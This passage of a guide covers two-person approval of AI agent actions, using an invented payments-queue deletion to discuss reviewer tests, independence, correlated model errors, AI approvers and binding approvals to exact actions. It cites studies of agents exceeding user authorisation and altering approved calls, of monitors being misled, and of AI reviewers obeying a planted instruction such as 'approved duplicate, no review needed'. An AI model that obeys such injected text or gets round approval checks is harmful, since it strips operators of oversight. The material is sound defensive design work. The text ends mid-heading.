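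| Production changes | Engineer who has worked on the affected system in the past three months | What depends on the system, which backups exist, how long a restore takes | The person who wrote or requested the change, and engineers who know only neighbouring systems |
| Data exports | The person responsible for the dataset, or a data protection specialist who knows it | Which fields identify people, who will receive them, what contracts and law allow | The person who asked for the data and the team that will use it |
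| Permission changes | Identity and access administrator | Everything the new role allows, including permissions it inherits from other roles | The person who would gain the access, and anyone who needs them to have it |

The exclusions rule out people with a stake in the action, but a reviewer also needs to be independent of the first controller. The exclusions can rule out the person who knows the most, such as the engineer who wrote a change. That engineer should explain the change to the reviewer but not approve it.

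PwC Singapore uses a similar division for an agentic system that drafts reports. According to IMDA, one team builds and monitors the system, while subject specialists review and approve its drafts. The specialists are more likely than the builders to notice an error in a paragraph about tax, for example.

The December outage shows why permission changes need a specialist. Reviewers can't tell much about what a role allows from its name. A reviewer who approves "operator, cost tools" (an invented name) may not realise that the role also lets its holder delete the environment those tools run in. The administrator and anyone testing that administrator should look up the role's full list of permissions.

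Some actions fit two rows. For example, deleting a queue of unprocessed payments is both a production change and a decision about customers' money. The company can look for one person who knows enough about both, or have a payments specialist decide after an engineer has answered their technical questions. The specialist has to be able to refuse if the answers don't satisfy them.

### A qualifying test with planted cases

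Candidates review a set of requests, some of them faulty, in a copy of the live system with the same screens and records a second controller would normally have. Nothing they approve takes effect. Similarly, the Department of Defense generally requires nuclear units to use training weapons in certification inspections.

The test needs faults that a first controller would miss, because those are the ones that reach a second controller. The best source is the company's own history: requests that an engineer approved and later regretted, or nearly did. If there are too few, staff can alter sound requests and try them on several engineers, keeping only those that at least one engineer approved. Typical faults would be:

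- a target with almost the same name as the right one
- a claim in the agent's explanation that the records contradict
- facts that were true when the agent wrote the request but have since changed
- an action that is correct but that nobody had authorised

The candidate must be able to find the evidence for every fault, or the test measures luck. The candidate should also write down the reason for each refusal, and a refusal for the wrong reason should count as a miss. For example, someone who rejects the deletion because "the agent seems too confident" has missed the actual fault, which is that 300 of the payments were not duplicates.

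Suppose the test contains 20 faulty requests and the candidate catches 18. Their measured catch rate is 90%, but 20 cases are few, and a slightly different set might have given 15 or 20. A 95% *Wilson interval*, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. With *p* for the measured rate, *n* for the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

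(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20, the range is (0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192, or about 70% to 97%. The simpler formula in many textbooks would give 77% to 103%, but a reviewer can't catch more than 100% of errors. Even for 20 out of 20, the lower end is only 84%.

More cases narrow the range only slowly. Catching 45 out of 50 gives a range of 79% to 96%, and catching 90 out of 100 gives 83% to 94%. At four minutes each, 100 faulty requests would take nearly seven hours, not counting the sound requests the candidate must also review. Twenty faulty requests is a reasonable compromise for a first qualification, as long as nobody treats the 90% as exact.

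With a pass mark of 18, some weak candidates will pass and some strong ones will fail. A candidate whose true catch rate is 70% will pass about 4% of the time, and one at 80% will pass about 21% of the time. A candidate who catches 90% of faults will fail almost one time in three. It seems fair to allow a second attempt, but retakes also help weak candidates. Someone with a true catch rate of 70% has about a 10% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A retake should use new cases, and the company should judge the candidate on all attempts together.

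A candidate can also be weak on one kind of fault without the total showing it. If the 20 faults are of four kinds, with five cases each, and both misses are of the same kind, the candidate caught only three of those five. The interval for that catch rate is 23% to 88%, which is too wide to establish a weakness, but the two misses are a good reason to test the candidate on that kind again.

### Sound requests that the reviewer refuses

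A candidate could catch all 20 faults by refusing every request, so the test also needs sound requests, mixed in at random and scored separately. If the candidate wrongly refuses three of 30 sound requests, the wrongful refusal rate is 10%, with an interval of about 3% to 26%.

The company should accept more wrong refusals when a mistake would cost more. The calculation of when a second review pays used an invented cost of $50 per review, including $10 for wrong refusals. A more cautious reviewer who refused twice as many sound requests would raise that cost to $60. If one action in 500 is harmful, the extra $10 is worth paying for the $200,000 deletion if the added caution raises the catch rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. For an action where a mistake would cost $50,000, the catch rate would have to rise by more than 10 points.

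The company should therefore set the limit separately for each type of action, and allow fewer wrong refusals where mistakes do little harm. It should also read the reasons candidates give, because one who refuses a sound request for lack of evidence may have found a problem with the request form.

Two in five requests in the test are faulty, compared with perhaps one in 500 in real work, and candidates know that someone has planted errors. They will look harder than they would at the end of a quiet shift. The result mainly shows what a person can do when they are trying, so the company still has to monitor what reviewers catch on the job.

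### Renewal and loss of skill

A reviewer's qualification should expire, and a year is a defensible period for most types of action, though that figure is a judgement rather than a research finding. The qualification should end sooner if the agent gets a new model or tool, or if the system it works on is redesigned. A new model may stop making the errors that the reviewer has learned to look for and start making others. The Department of Defense similarly requires recertification after any significant modification to procedures, equipment, software or facilities.

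A full retest after every update would be excessive. Ten new cases, based on errors the updated agent made in trials, would show whether the reviewer is badly out of date, but so short a test could easily miss a decline from 90% to 80%. A company that updates its agent every month will have to pool the results of several short tests.

Reviewers also lose skill when the agent takes over the work they used to do. An engineer who last cleared a stuck queue by hand two years ago will have forgotten what a healthy one looks like, and reading the agent's requests won't remind them. Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework added material on this loss of "tradecraft" and how it affects business continuity. The payments company could have each second controller spend a day a month doing the underlying work without the agent, and suspend the qualification of anyone who has done none for three months.

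New reviewers need some protection while they learn, so the company could follow the Air Force's rule on interim certification and bar a newly qualified second controller from reviewing requests by a first controller who is also new. This is easy to arrange during the day, but it may leave no eligible reviewer at night, when few people are available. The company should check the roster before adopting the rule.

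### Choosing the reviewer for the deletion

The on-call engineer approved the restart, which has already gone ahead. The payments company has three people it could ask at 02:17 to approve the deletion (the people and their details are invented).

The head of engineering is awake because an alert woke everyone on the management list. Nobody would question a refusal from them. But they last worked on the payment systems four years ago, have never taken the test and can't open the ledger without asking for access.

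Another engineer on the same team built the queue and knows exactly what a deletion does, but they went to bed at 01:30 after a 14-hour day. They also know the software much better than the payments in it, and the agent's claim is about the payments.

The last candidate is a payment operations specialist on the night shift, who started at 22:00 and has no other urgent work. They spend most of their time matching payments against bank confirmations, which is how one would check whether the 3,100 entries are duplicates. They can open both the queue and the ledger. They report to a different manager from the on-call engineer, and company rules forbid anyone in engineering to overrule their refusal. In an August test that included queue deletions, held after the agent's last model update, they caught 18 of 20 planted faults and wrongly refused three of 30 sound requests.

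The company should choose the specialist, even though they are the most junior of the three. The head of engineering can find answers to the specialist's technical questions about the queue but has no vote. Both faults the specialist missed in August were requests whose facts had changed after the agent wrote them, so the specialist should open the queue and count what is in it now before deciding.

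## Making the second review independent, and whether an AI can provide it

The payment operations specialist is qualified to judge the deletion, but a qualified reviewer can still repeat the engineer's mistake. A second review is independent if whatever led the first controller to approve a harmful action is unlikely to mislead the second controller too. This requires independence of person, interest, information and judgment. Reviewers can have three of these and lack the fourth, so the company should check each one. The practical checks are based mostly on reasoning, not experiments.

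### Four kinds of independence and how to check them

*Independence of person* means that the two approvals come from two human beings. Stopping an account from approving its own request isn't enough, because many engineers have both an everyday account and an administrator account. An engineer's agent can also start a second agent that files the request, which then seems unconnected to the engineer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that every consequential agent action should be traceable to a human principal, the person whose authority the agent is using. The approval software should therefore trace each account and agent to a person in the staff records, then check that they are different people. To test this, an engineer can file a harmless request and try to approve it through every other account and agent they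 can use.

*Independence of interest* means that the second controller gains nothing by approving. Two people with different managers can still have bonuses that depend on the same target, such as restoring failed services within 30 minutes. For each pair on the roster, the company can look up their closest common manager and compare the targets that affect their pay. If one manager sets both people's pay, or if both lose money when work is delayed, the company should choose a different second controller. In a company of 40 people, almost everyone has the same boss within two steps, so the company may only be able to choose someone with different targets.

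*Independence of information* means that at least some of the evidence comes from a source other than the agent and the first controller. To show this, the reviewer names a record that supports the most important fact and that neither the agent nor the engineer could have written or changed. The agent's summary of the queue would not qualify.

Tests of software approvers give some evidence of how much it matters what an approver can see. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-up command that deletes only temporary files in one project but the source code in another, depending on a file that the command refers to. An approver who reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated container, shows an AI approver what changed, and undoes the change if the approver blocks it. In a benchmark that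 hid the harm inside a tool, Caper let harm through in 7.8% of dangerous tasks, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems, most of which judged only text. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of the same tasks, so its better result didn't come simply from being stricter.

*Independence of judgment* means that the second controller decides before seeing the first controller's view. Many approval screens instead show the first controller's name and a green tick at the top. The software can hide the first controller's decision and comments until the second controller has recorded their own. The company can then check the log times to see whether the second controller decided before first opening the comments.

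Hiding the engineer's decision achieves little if requests reach the second controller only after the engineer has approved them, because the second controller can guess the decision. The company could send each request to both people at once. This also saves time, although the second controller will sometimes review a request that the engineer refuses. The second controller can still ask the engineer factual questions, as long as the engineer answers without giving a verdict.

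### Rotation and familiarity

Two people who always approve each other's requests may stop checking them, and an engineer who wants to collude needs only one willing partner. NIST therefore suggests rotating the duty. But frequent rotation can mean that someone who has never seen the queue reviews the deletion, and reviewers often notice a wrong number because they know the system.

The company can keep the same people on the same systems and rotate who reviews whose requests. Suppose it has five people qualified to review payment deletions, and the software picks one at random. An engineer with one corrupt friend in this pool would get that friend one time in five. If the engineer could withdraw and refile a request, three attempts would raise the chance to 49%, so a refiled request should return to the original reviewer.

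At night, only one reviewer may be available. If so, someone on another shift could reread a sample of that reviewer's approvals each week. This would come too late to stop a bad deletion, but it might reveal that the reviewer approves everything.

### How shared errors weaken a second review

Let m1 be the share of harmful actions the first controller misses, and m2 the share the second misses. If their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is m1 × m2, or 4% if each misses 20%.

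Usually the misses are related. The correlation between them, r, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both people always miss the same actions. The share that both miss is

m1 × m2 + r × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

The square root is the product of the two reviewers' standard deviations, which measure how much each reviewer's results vary between a miss and a catch. Multiplying it by r gives the covariance, which here is the extra share of harmful actions that both miss because their errors are related. If each reviewer misses 20% and r = 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12% of harmful actions, three times the 4% that two independent reviewers would both miss.

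| r | Harmful actions that both miss | Share of the first controller's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The last column is the catch rate d used to calculate when a second review pays. If both people have the same miss rate m, d equals (1 − m) × (1 − r), so a correlation of r = 0.5 halves the value of the second review. For the deletion that could cost $200,000, if one action in 500 is harmful, a review by an independent colleague saves $320 on average, and a review at r = 0.5 saves $160.

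Reviewers who have never met can still make correlated errors, because some harmful actions are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of all harmful actions are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each reviewer independently misses 40% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all harmful actions, and both miss the same 8%, which is a correlation of r = 0.25. Using two people who report to different managers and decide separately doesn't change this, but choosing reviewers with different knowledge can.

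A less accurate second reviewer can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the engineer misses 20% of harmful actions. Adding a second engineer who misses only 10%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first engineer's, leaves 8% undetected. Adding a payments specialist who misses 30%, with no correlation, leaves 6%. The company can estimate the correlation by having both people review the same planted cases.

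### The case for an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer can answer within seconds in the middle of the night, costs little per request, and doesn't get tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. In each session, researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

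The correlation r can also be calculated from the published counts. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed, so 110 got past both. That gives an r of about 0.09, which is close to independence. But low correlation helps only if the second reviewer is also good at catching commands that should be blocked. The testers caught so few that adding their decisions to the classifier's would have stopped only six more.

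Anthropic sells the product, and the study compared it with people clicking through prompts in a test environment that wasn't their own. A second controller who checks a payment against bank records is doing a quite different task. The result still gives companies reason not to assume that an untested second reviewer is safer because they are human.

### What current products approve

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most permission prompts with the classifier. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, and announced on 22 October that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the outputs of its tools, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

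In tests of an earlier version, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user authorised. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

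OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that cross the sandbox boundary. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it approved 99.1% of such requests in a sample of OpenAI's own work and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of an overeager agent. They warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, because testers found ways to mislead it.

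Both products mainly check whether the agent is doing what the user wants. Auto-review approves nominally risky actions if the user has explicitly requested them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* similarly allows high-risk actions to be approved automatically if the user has given enough authorisation. That is reasonable for a tool that replaces user confirmation, but if the engineer were acting in bad faith, their instruction to delete the queue would still count in favour of approval.

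Neither company presents its approver as a replacement for careful review of the most serious actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Correlated errors between language models

If the agent and its AI reviewer make the same mistakes, the review adds little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The 60% measures how often two wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong, so it is not a value of r.

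*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r, the average correlation between judges' errors, directly. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and r was 0.39, with correlations between individual pairs of models ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is k / (1 + (k − 1) × r), which gives 2.2 for these nine models. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would have happened less than once if their errors had been independent.

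At r = 0.39, if two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful actions, about 10% of harmful actions would get past both. However, the correlation comes from judging sentence pairs, which is very different from reviewing a queue of payments. A model was also counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently.

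Newer models still have this problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 programming requests. All ten failed on 16% of the chains at the first attempt, and all ten succeeded on another 16%. If their failures had been unrelated, the expected number of such chains would have been below one. Part of the overlap reflects hard tasks. But when Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, they were right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

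Using a different developer's model for the review may help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from the second reviewer being better rather than different. The study is a single-author preprint, and Song excluded one of its comparison records as unreliable.

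A company also has to confirm that the outside review took place. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) requires that the reviewer received the complete material, produced a usable response, and was independent in provider and computing resources. In the paper's tests, the software could count a cancelled review as completed.

### Misleading input and missing accountability

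AI reviewers tend to accept claims in the material they review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) benchmarked AI code reviewers, and in one task every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both described it as working. Across the benchmark, reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but found the bug in only 56.2%, so giving an AI reviewer access to the evidence does not ensure that it will interpret it correctly.

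An AI reviewer can also treat the text it is reviewing as instructions. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. Three AI agents found only 1.3% to 3.9% of the valid concerns that human reviewers had raised, and in several cases an agent obeyed the file it was supposed to audit. A payment reference containing the words "approved duplicate, no review needed" could similarly lead an AI reviewer to skip its check.

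Claude Code's classifier avoids some of this by not reading tool outputs, but it also loses evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a target, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. In the stuck queue example, a classifier designed this way wouldn't be influenced by the agent's claim about duplicates, but it couldn't check the claim either.

An AI reviewer also can't be held accountable as a person can, because it can't lose its job or answer a regulator's questions under oath. It is worth making a named employee responsible for the reviewer's settings, but that employee will not have judged this particular deletion. If the AI counts as the second controller, the engineer is the only human who agreed to the deletion, so the arrangement is a one-human design with an automated check.

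### An AI that can refuse and an AI that can approve

These objections are much weaker against an AI that may only refuse a request or escalate it to a person. If the AI misses something, both humans still have to approve the request. Suppose the engineer and the specialist would together let 12% of harmful actions through, and the AI stops a quarter of those. The share falls to 9%, even though the AI would be a poor reviewer on its own.

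An AI reviewer will also refuse some sound requests. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured, an agent that files 90 requests a night would have a sound one blocked about every three nights. The rate could well be higher for deletions, since Anthropic measured it on ordinary coding work.

People may also review a request less carefully if they know an AI has already checked it. The software should therefore not display "no concerns found" before the second controller decides. If the AI flags a concern, the software can show it after the decision and require the controller to respond before the action runs.

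Whoever runs the agent must not be able to switch off the AI's veto. In Claude Code, "hard deny" rules block some actions even if the user asks for them, but Anthropic notes that the user can leave auto mode or run the command themselves. OpenAI says Codex lets a user override a denial for one retry of the exact action, though the reviewer may deny it again. The payments company should enforce its veto in the system that holds the queue, where the engineer cannot control it.

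AI approval is better suited to the lower tiers, where staff can undo a mistake. Meta's RADAR system automatically reviews and merges lower-risk code changes and sends riskier ones to people. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that engineers reverted changes merged by RADAR a third as often as other changes. This suggests that the division of work is practical, but it doesn't show that the AI reviews better than people do, because lower-risk changes would likely be reverted less often anyway.

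Companies can also require a person to approve particular actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code never automatically approves a tool that matches an explicit "ask" rule. The approval request presumably goes to the user running the session, so the company would still need a separate way to send it to the second controller.

For actions that need two approvals, the second controller should be a person. If an AI reliably caught more of the engineer's mistakes than the specialist did, the company should use it, but only as an additional check that can refuse the action. The AI's approval should not count as the second approval, even when no qualified person is available.

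### The four checks on the deletion

The payments company now applies the checks to the engineer and the specialist (the new details are invented). Staff records link the engineer to three accounts and the specialist to one, with no account in common. Their closest common manager is the chief operating officer, who sets neither person's pay. The engineer's team has a target for restoring services quickly, while the specialist's target is the share of payments matched correctly.

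The request currently fails the information check because its only evidence is the agent's own explanation. Before deciding, the specialist has to use the bank's payment confirmations, which would pass because neither the agent nor the engineer can edit them.

The second controller's judgment is only partly independent. The company's software sends the specialist a request after the engineer has approved it, so the specialist knows that the engineer agreed, but the software hides the engineer's comment, "all dupes, safe to delete".

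An AI reviewer from a different developer than the agent's also reads the request and raises no objection. The software doesn't show this result to the specialist or count it as an approval.

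## Carrying out an approval, from the agent's request to execution

The payment operations specialist can judge the deletion only if the request describes it accurately, and their decision matters only if the company's systems obey it. An approval should go through these steps:

1. The agent proposes an action by calling a tool.
2. A system outside the agent holds the call before it has any effect.
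3. That system builds the approval request from the call itself.
4. It sends the request to an eligible second controller.
5. The second controller approves, refuses or returns the request.
6. If they approve, the system executes exactly what they approved.
7. The system records the decision and the result.

The agent can supply an explanation, but it controls none of the steps after the first.

### Holding the action outside the agent

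A line in the agent's prompt such as "ask before deleting anything" makes the model more likely to ask, but it doesn't enforce approval, because the deletion tool still works if the model calls it without asking. Suppose an agent follows the instruction 99% of the time and has reason to delete something 20 times a month (both figures are invented). It will make an unapproved deletion about once every five months. The instruction is still worth including, because an agent that expects a review can gather evidence for it. But as Surapani and colleagues argue, the agent is not an inherently trusted decision-maker, so something else has to check each tool call when the agent makes it.

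The system that executes approved actions, not the agent, should therefore have the credentials to delete a queue. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes one way to hold an action, using a service that runs multi-step workflows. The workflow pauses and issues a token, and a separate approval application shows the decision to the reviewer. When the reviewer decides, the application sends the token back with a success or failure message, and the workflow continues or stops. AWS also offers simpler confirmation prompts, but says they better suit cases where the user is also the approver.

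Some agents write a program that calls several tools, instead of calling them one at a time. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the finished code for tool calls before running it, and pauses if any of them needs approval.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a monitor that tracks where an agent's files come from and blocks actions that break the user's restrictions. For one agent, the monitor cut the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, but it still missed about one violation in nine.

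The holding system also has to save the exact call. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software stores the tool, its parameters and the records they refer to, then sends the request. After an approval, it resumes from the stored copy. While the agent waits for a decision, it can do other work. At the payments company, that could include reading logs, but the software should block the agent from changing the queue while the specialist is reviewing it.

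### Stripe's two-party approvals

Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* documents a commercial version of this sequence. Stripe processes payments for other businesses. An administrator can write rules that hold sensitive actions on the business's account, such as refunds or changes to bank details, until a designated reviewer decides. The administrator can narrow a rule with three kinds of condition and combine them with "and" or "or":

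- amount, such as refunds above a threshold
- actor, meaning particular team members or AI agents
- rate, meaning too many requests within a certain period

Stripe recognises agents by their API keys, the credentials that software uses to act on an account. According to Stripe's *API keys*, a customer can tag a key as belonging to an autonomous agent, and approval rules then apply to it automatically. The rules work the same whatever the agent's prompt contains. The default rules, which customers can change or delete, cover refunds, subscription cancellations, outbound payments and transfers, payouts and currency conversions.

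When an agent attempts one of these actions, Stripe returns an error and files an approval request. The agent's software can add a justification. Stripe completes the action automatically if the reviewer approves it and discards it if the reviewer denies it. Requests expire if nobody approves them within 14 days.

Creating, changing or deleting an approval rule can also require approval. A company should turn this on early, since otherwise a single administrator decides which actions need a second person.

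Stripe doesn't let users approve their own requests, but it counts an agent's key as an independent actor. If an agent requests a refund, the reviewer may therefore be the only person who has agreed to it. On accounts with a single member, Stripe allows two-party rules only for agent keys, so the only person involved is the owner, who approves requests from their own agent.

A larger company that wants two humans to approve a request should designate reviewers who don't supervise the agent and require the first controller's agreement in its own software before the request reaches Stripe. Stripe's rules don't cover the payments company's own system, where the stuck queue is, so the company has to build a similar hold there.

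### A complete request for the deletion

A vague request for the deletion might read: "Clean up stuck payment queue to finish recovery. Entries are duplicates. Approve?" The wording would be the same if the queue held 31,000 payments or if the agent had picked the wrong queue, so a reviewer could only decide whether to trust the agent.

A complete request would look like this (the new details are invented):

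- Target: the queue "payouts-retry" in the live payment system.
- Current state: paused, with 3,100 entries worth $1.24 million at 02:19. The oldest entry dates from 23:52.
- Exact change: permanently delete the 3,100 payments in the attached list, and nothing that arrives later.
- Reason, according to the agent: the entries duplicate payments that have already gone through, so customers would be paid twice if the queue resumed.
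- Evidence: the agent compared amounts and recipients with the company's payment log. The bank's confirmations are available here, but nobody has compared the entries with them.
- What cannot be undone: the system keeps no copy of deleted entries. Staff would have to reconstruct any real payment from customers' orders.
- Alternatives: leave the queue paused, which delays any real payments in it, or delete only the entries that the bank's confirmations show to be duplicates.

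The software fills in the request's target and exact change from the held call, and reads the current state from the queue. The agent writes the reason, which the request labels as the agent's claim. The evidence entry matters most for the specialist because it shows which check is still missing.

Hossain and colleagues measured how much such details help. They gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four approval screens and had them decide on six harmful and six harmless requests. The first screen had a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, and the third added the user's original restrictions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth had the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect.

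| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restrictions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked steps and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. The analysis was exploratory, and the volunteers judged invented scenarios rather than their own employer's payments. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, so reviewers still need to check the records when a request is complete.

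The fourth screen described an action's effect without labelling it a violation, and the payments company should do the same. "Deletes 3,100 payments, none checked against bank confirmations" gives the specialist a reason to look, whereas the label "low risk" could encourage them to skip the check.

### Approving, refusing and returning

Stripe's reviewers can approve or deny a request, but other products offer more choices. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer edit an action's parameters before approving it. The coding agent Devin lets people comment on its plans.

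Editing a proposed action suits a user working with their own agent, but it causes problems when two people must approve the action. If the specialist changed the list of payments and then approved it, the engineer would not have agreed to the new list, and the specialist would be approving their own work. It is better to let the specialist return the request with an explanation of what needs to change. The agent can then propose a new action for both people to approve.

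A refusal means the action should not happen at all. The agent should receive the reason for a refusal or a return, and any later request for the same queue should display that reason. Otherwise, the next reviewer might approve something a colleague already found to be wrong.

### Tying the approval to one exact action

EU payment law provides a useful model for binding an approval to an action. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets security rules for electronic payments. When a customer authorises a remote payment, the security check produces an authentication code. Article 5 requires *dynamic linking*, which has four parts:

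- The customer sees the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and payee.
- The payment provider accepts the code only for the original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

For example, a code for paying €400 to a landlord can't authorise €4,000 to the landlord or €400 to anyone else. Under Article 4, the provider may accept the code only once. The provider must also protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering, because otherwise the customer could see one payment and approve another.

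Dynamic linking does not show that a payment is wise. If a fraudster persuades a customer to pay the wrong account, the customer will still produce a valid code for that account. Similarly, binding ensures that the company deletes the payments the specialist approved, but only the specialist's checks can show whether it should delete them.

An agent's action can have many more relevant details than an amount and a payee. Software can check them all at once with a *hash*, a short string calculated from all the details, which in practice changes if any of them changes. The approval contains the hash of the action the reviewer saw. Just before acting, the executing system recalculates the hash and stops if it has changed.

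This works only if the software always writes the same action in the same way. Otherwise, listing the same payments in a different order would produce a different hash. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a specification from a security company, therefore requires a standard form for every action.

The system should execute the stored call instead of asking the agent to make it again. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents ask before acting, models sometimes changed details when they issued a call after approval. A strict comparison rejected 66 calls that used the right tool. Some differed from the approved call only in form, but someone would have to work out which ones. *Never the Number* (2026) offers a good general rule that a component that can fabricate information may influence which action it proposes, but never which action is executed.

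### What makes an approval invalid, and how long it lasts

The specification by Wu, Zhang and Wang also lists changes after which nobody may reuse an approval. Applied to the deletion, the main ones are:

- The action changes, for example if the list gains or loses a payment.
- The evidence changes, for example if the bank corrects a confirmation.
- The relevant circumstances change, for example if someone restarts the queue.
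- The company changes the approval rules.
- The approval's time runs out.

An invalid approval is not a refusal. The specialist may well approve the action again after looking at what changed.

The company has to choose which circumstances are relevant to an approval. An approval that depended on the failing service's error rate, which changes every second, would become invalid before anyone could use it. The number of payments in the queue is relevant because a new arrival could mean that something is still writing to the queue.

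The first of two time limits is how long a request can wait for a decision. Stripe allows 14 days, which might be acceptable for a refund of a fixed amount, but at the payments company the facts could change within minutes. The second is how long an approval remains usable. Stripe hardly needs this limit because it completes approved actions automatically.

In the opinion column *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky suggests that a five-minute permission is easier to audit than one that lasts all afternoon. The payments company could let a request wait 30 minutes for approval, then allow five minutes for execution. These limits are judgements, and a company should adjust them to how fast its own data changes. It should decide separately what staff should do when a request expires unanswered.

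An approval should work only once because software often retries after an error. If the connection fails during a payment, the payment may have gone through even though the software received no confirmation, and a retry under a reusable approval could pay the recipient twice. A single-use approval makes the retry fail, and someone can then check the bank account before requesting another payment.

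An approval must work only once, even if several copies of the software try to use it at the same moment. Wu and colleagues had 32 attempts compete for one approval, and exactly one succeeded in each of 100 runs. They used a small demonstration system, so the test shows that the rule is workable but doesn't establish that a particular company's software follows it.

They also require the final check and the action to happen as one indivisible step. If the system checked the queue and deleted it a second later, a payment could arrive in between. Many databases can combine the check and the deletion in a transaction, which either completes fully or changes nothing.

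### Approving a plan or each action

An agent repairing a service might take 15 steps, and approving its whole plan at once would save time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes ACE, a research system that asks for a single decision on an abstract plan. Devin asks people to approve its plan and, later, the code it has written.

The specification by Wu, Zhang and Wang doesn't allow approval of a plan, or of an action whose target is still undecided, because the details that make an action harmful may not exist yet. For example, "Remove duplicates from the queue" could be a sensible plan even if the agent later chose the wrong 3,100 payments to remove.

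Approving each action separately can also fail when a request's risk depends on earlier actions. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look normal, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

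Payment law lets one code authorise a batch of payments if the code is specific to the total amount and the payees. The Central Bank of Malta asked whether the code must be specific to every payee's account number, since a batch might contain thousands. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* confirms that it must, and that changing, adding or removing one account number makes the code invalid.

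The queue deletion can work the same way, with a single approval covering 3,100 identified payments. For longer work, the company can have both people agree on the plan first, then approve each high-risk action once its details are fixed. Each action's approval request should show the plan and the steps the agent has already taken. This takes longer than approving only the plan, but only the few actions in the two-approval tier need it.

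### The record and the specialist's decision

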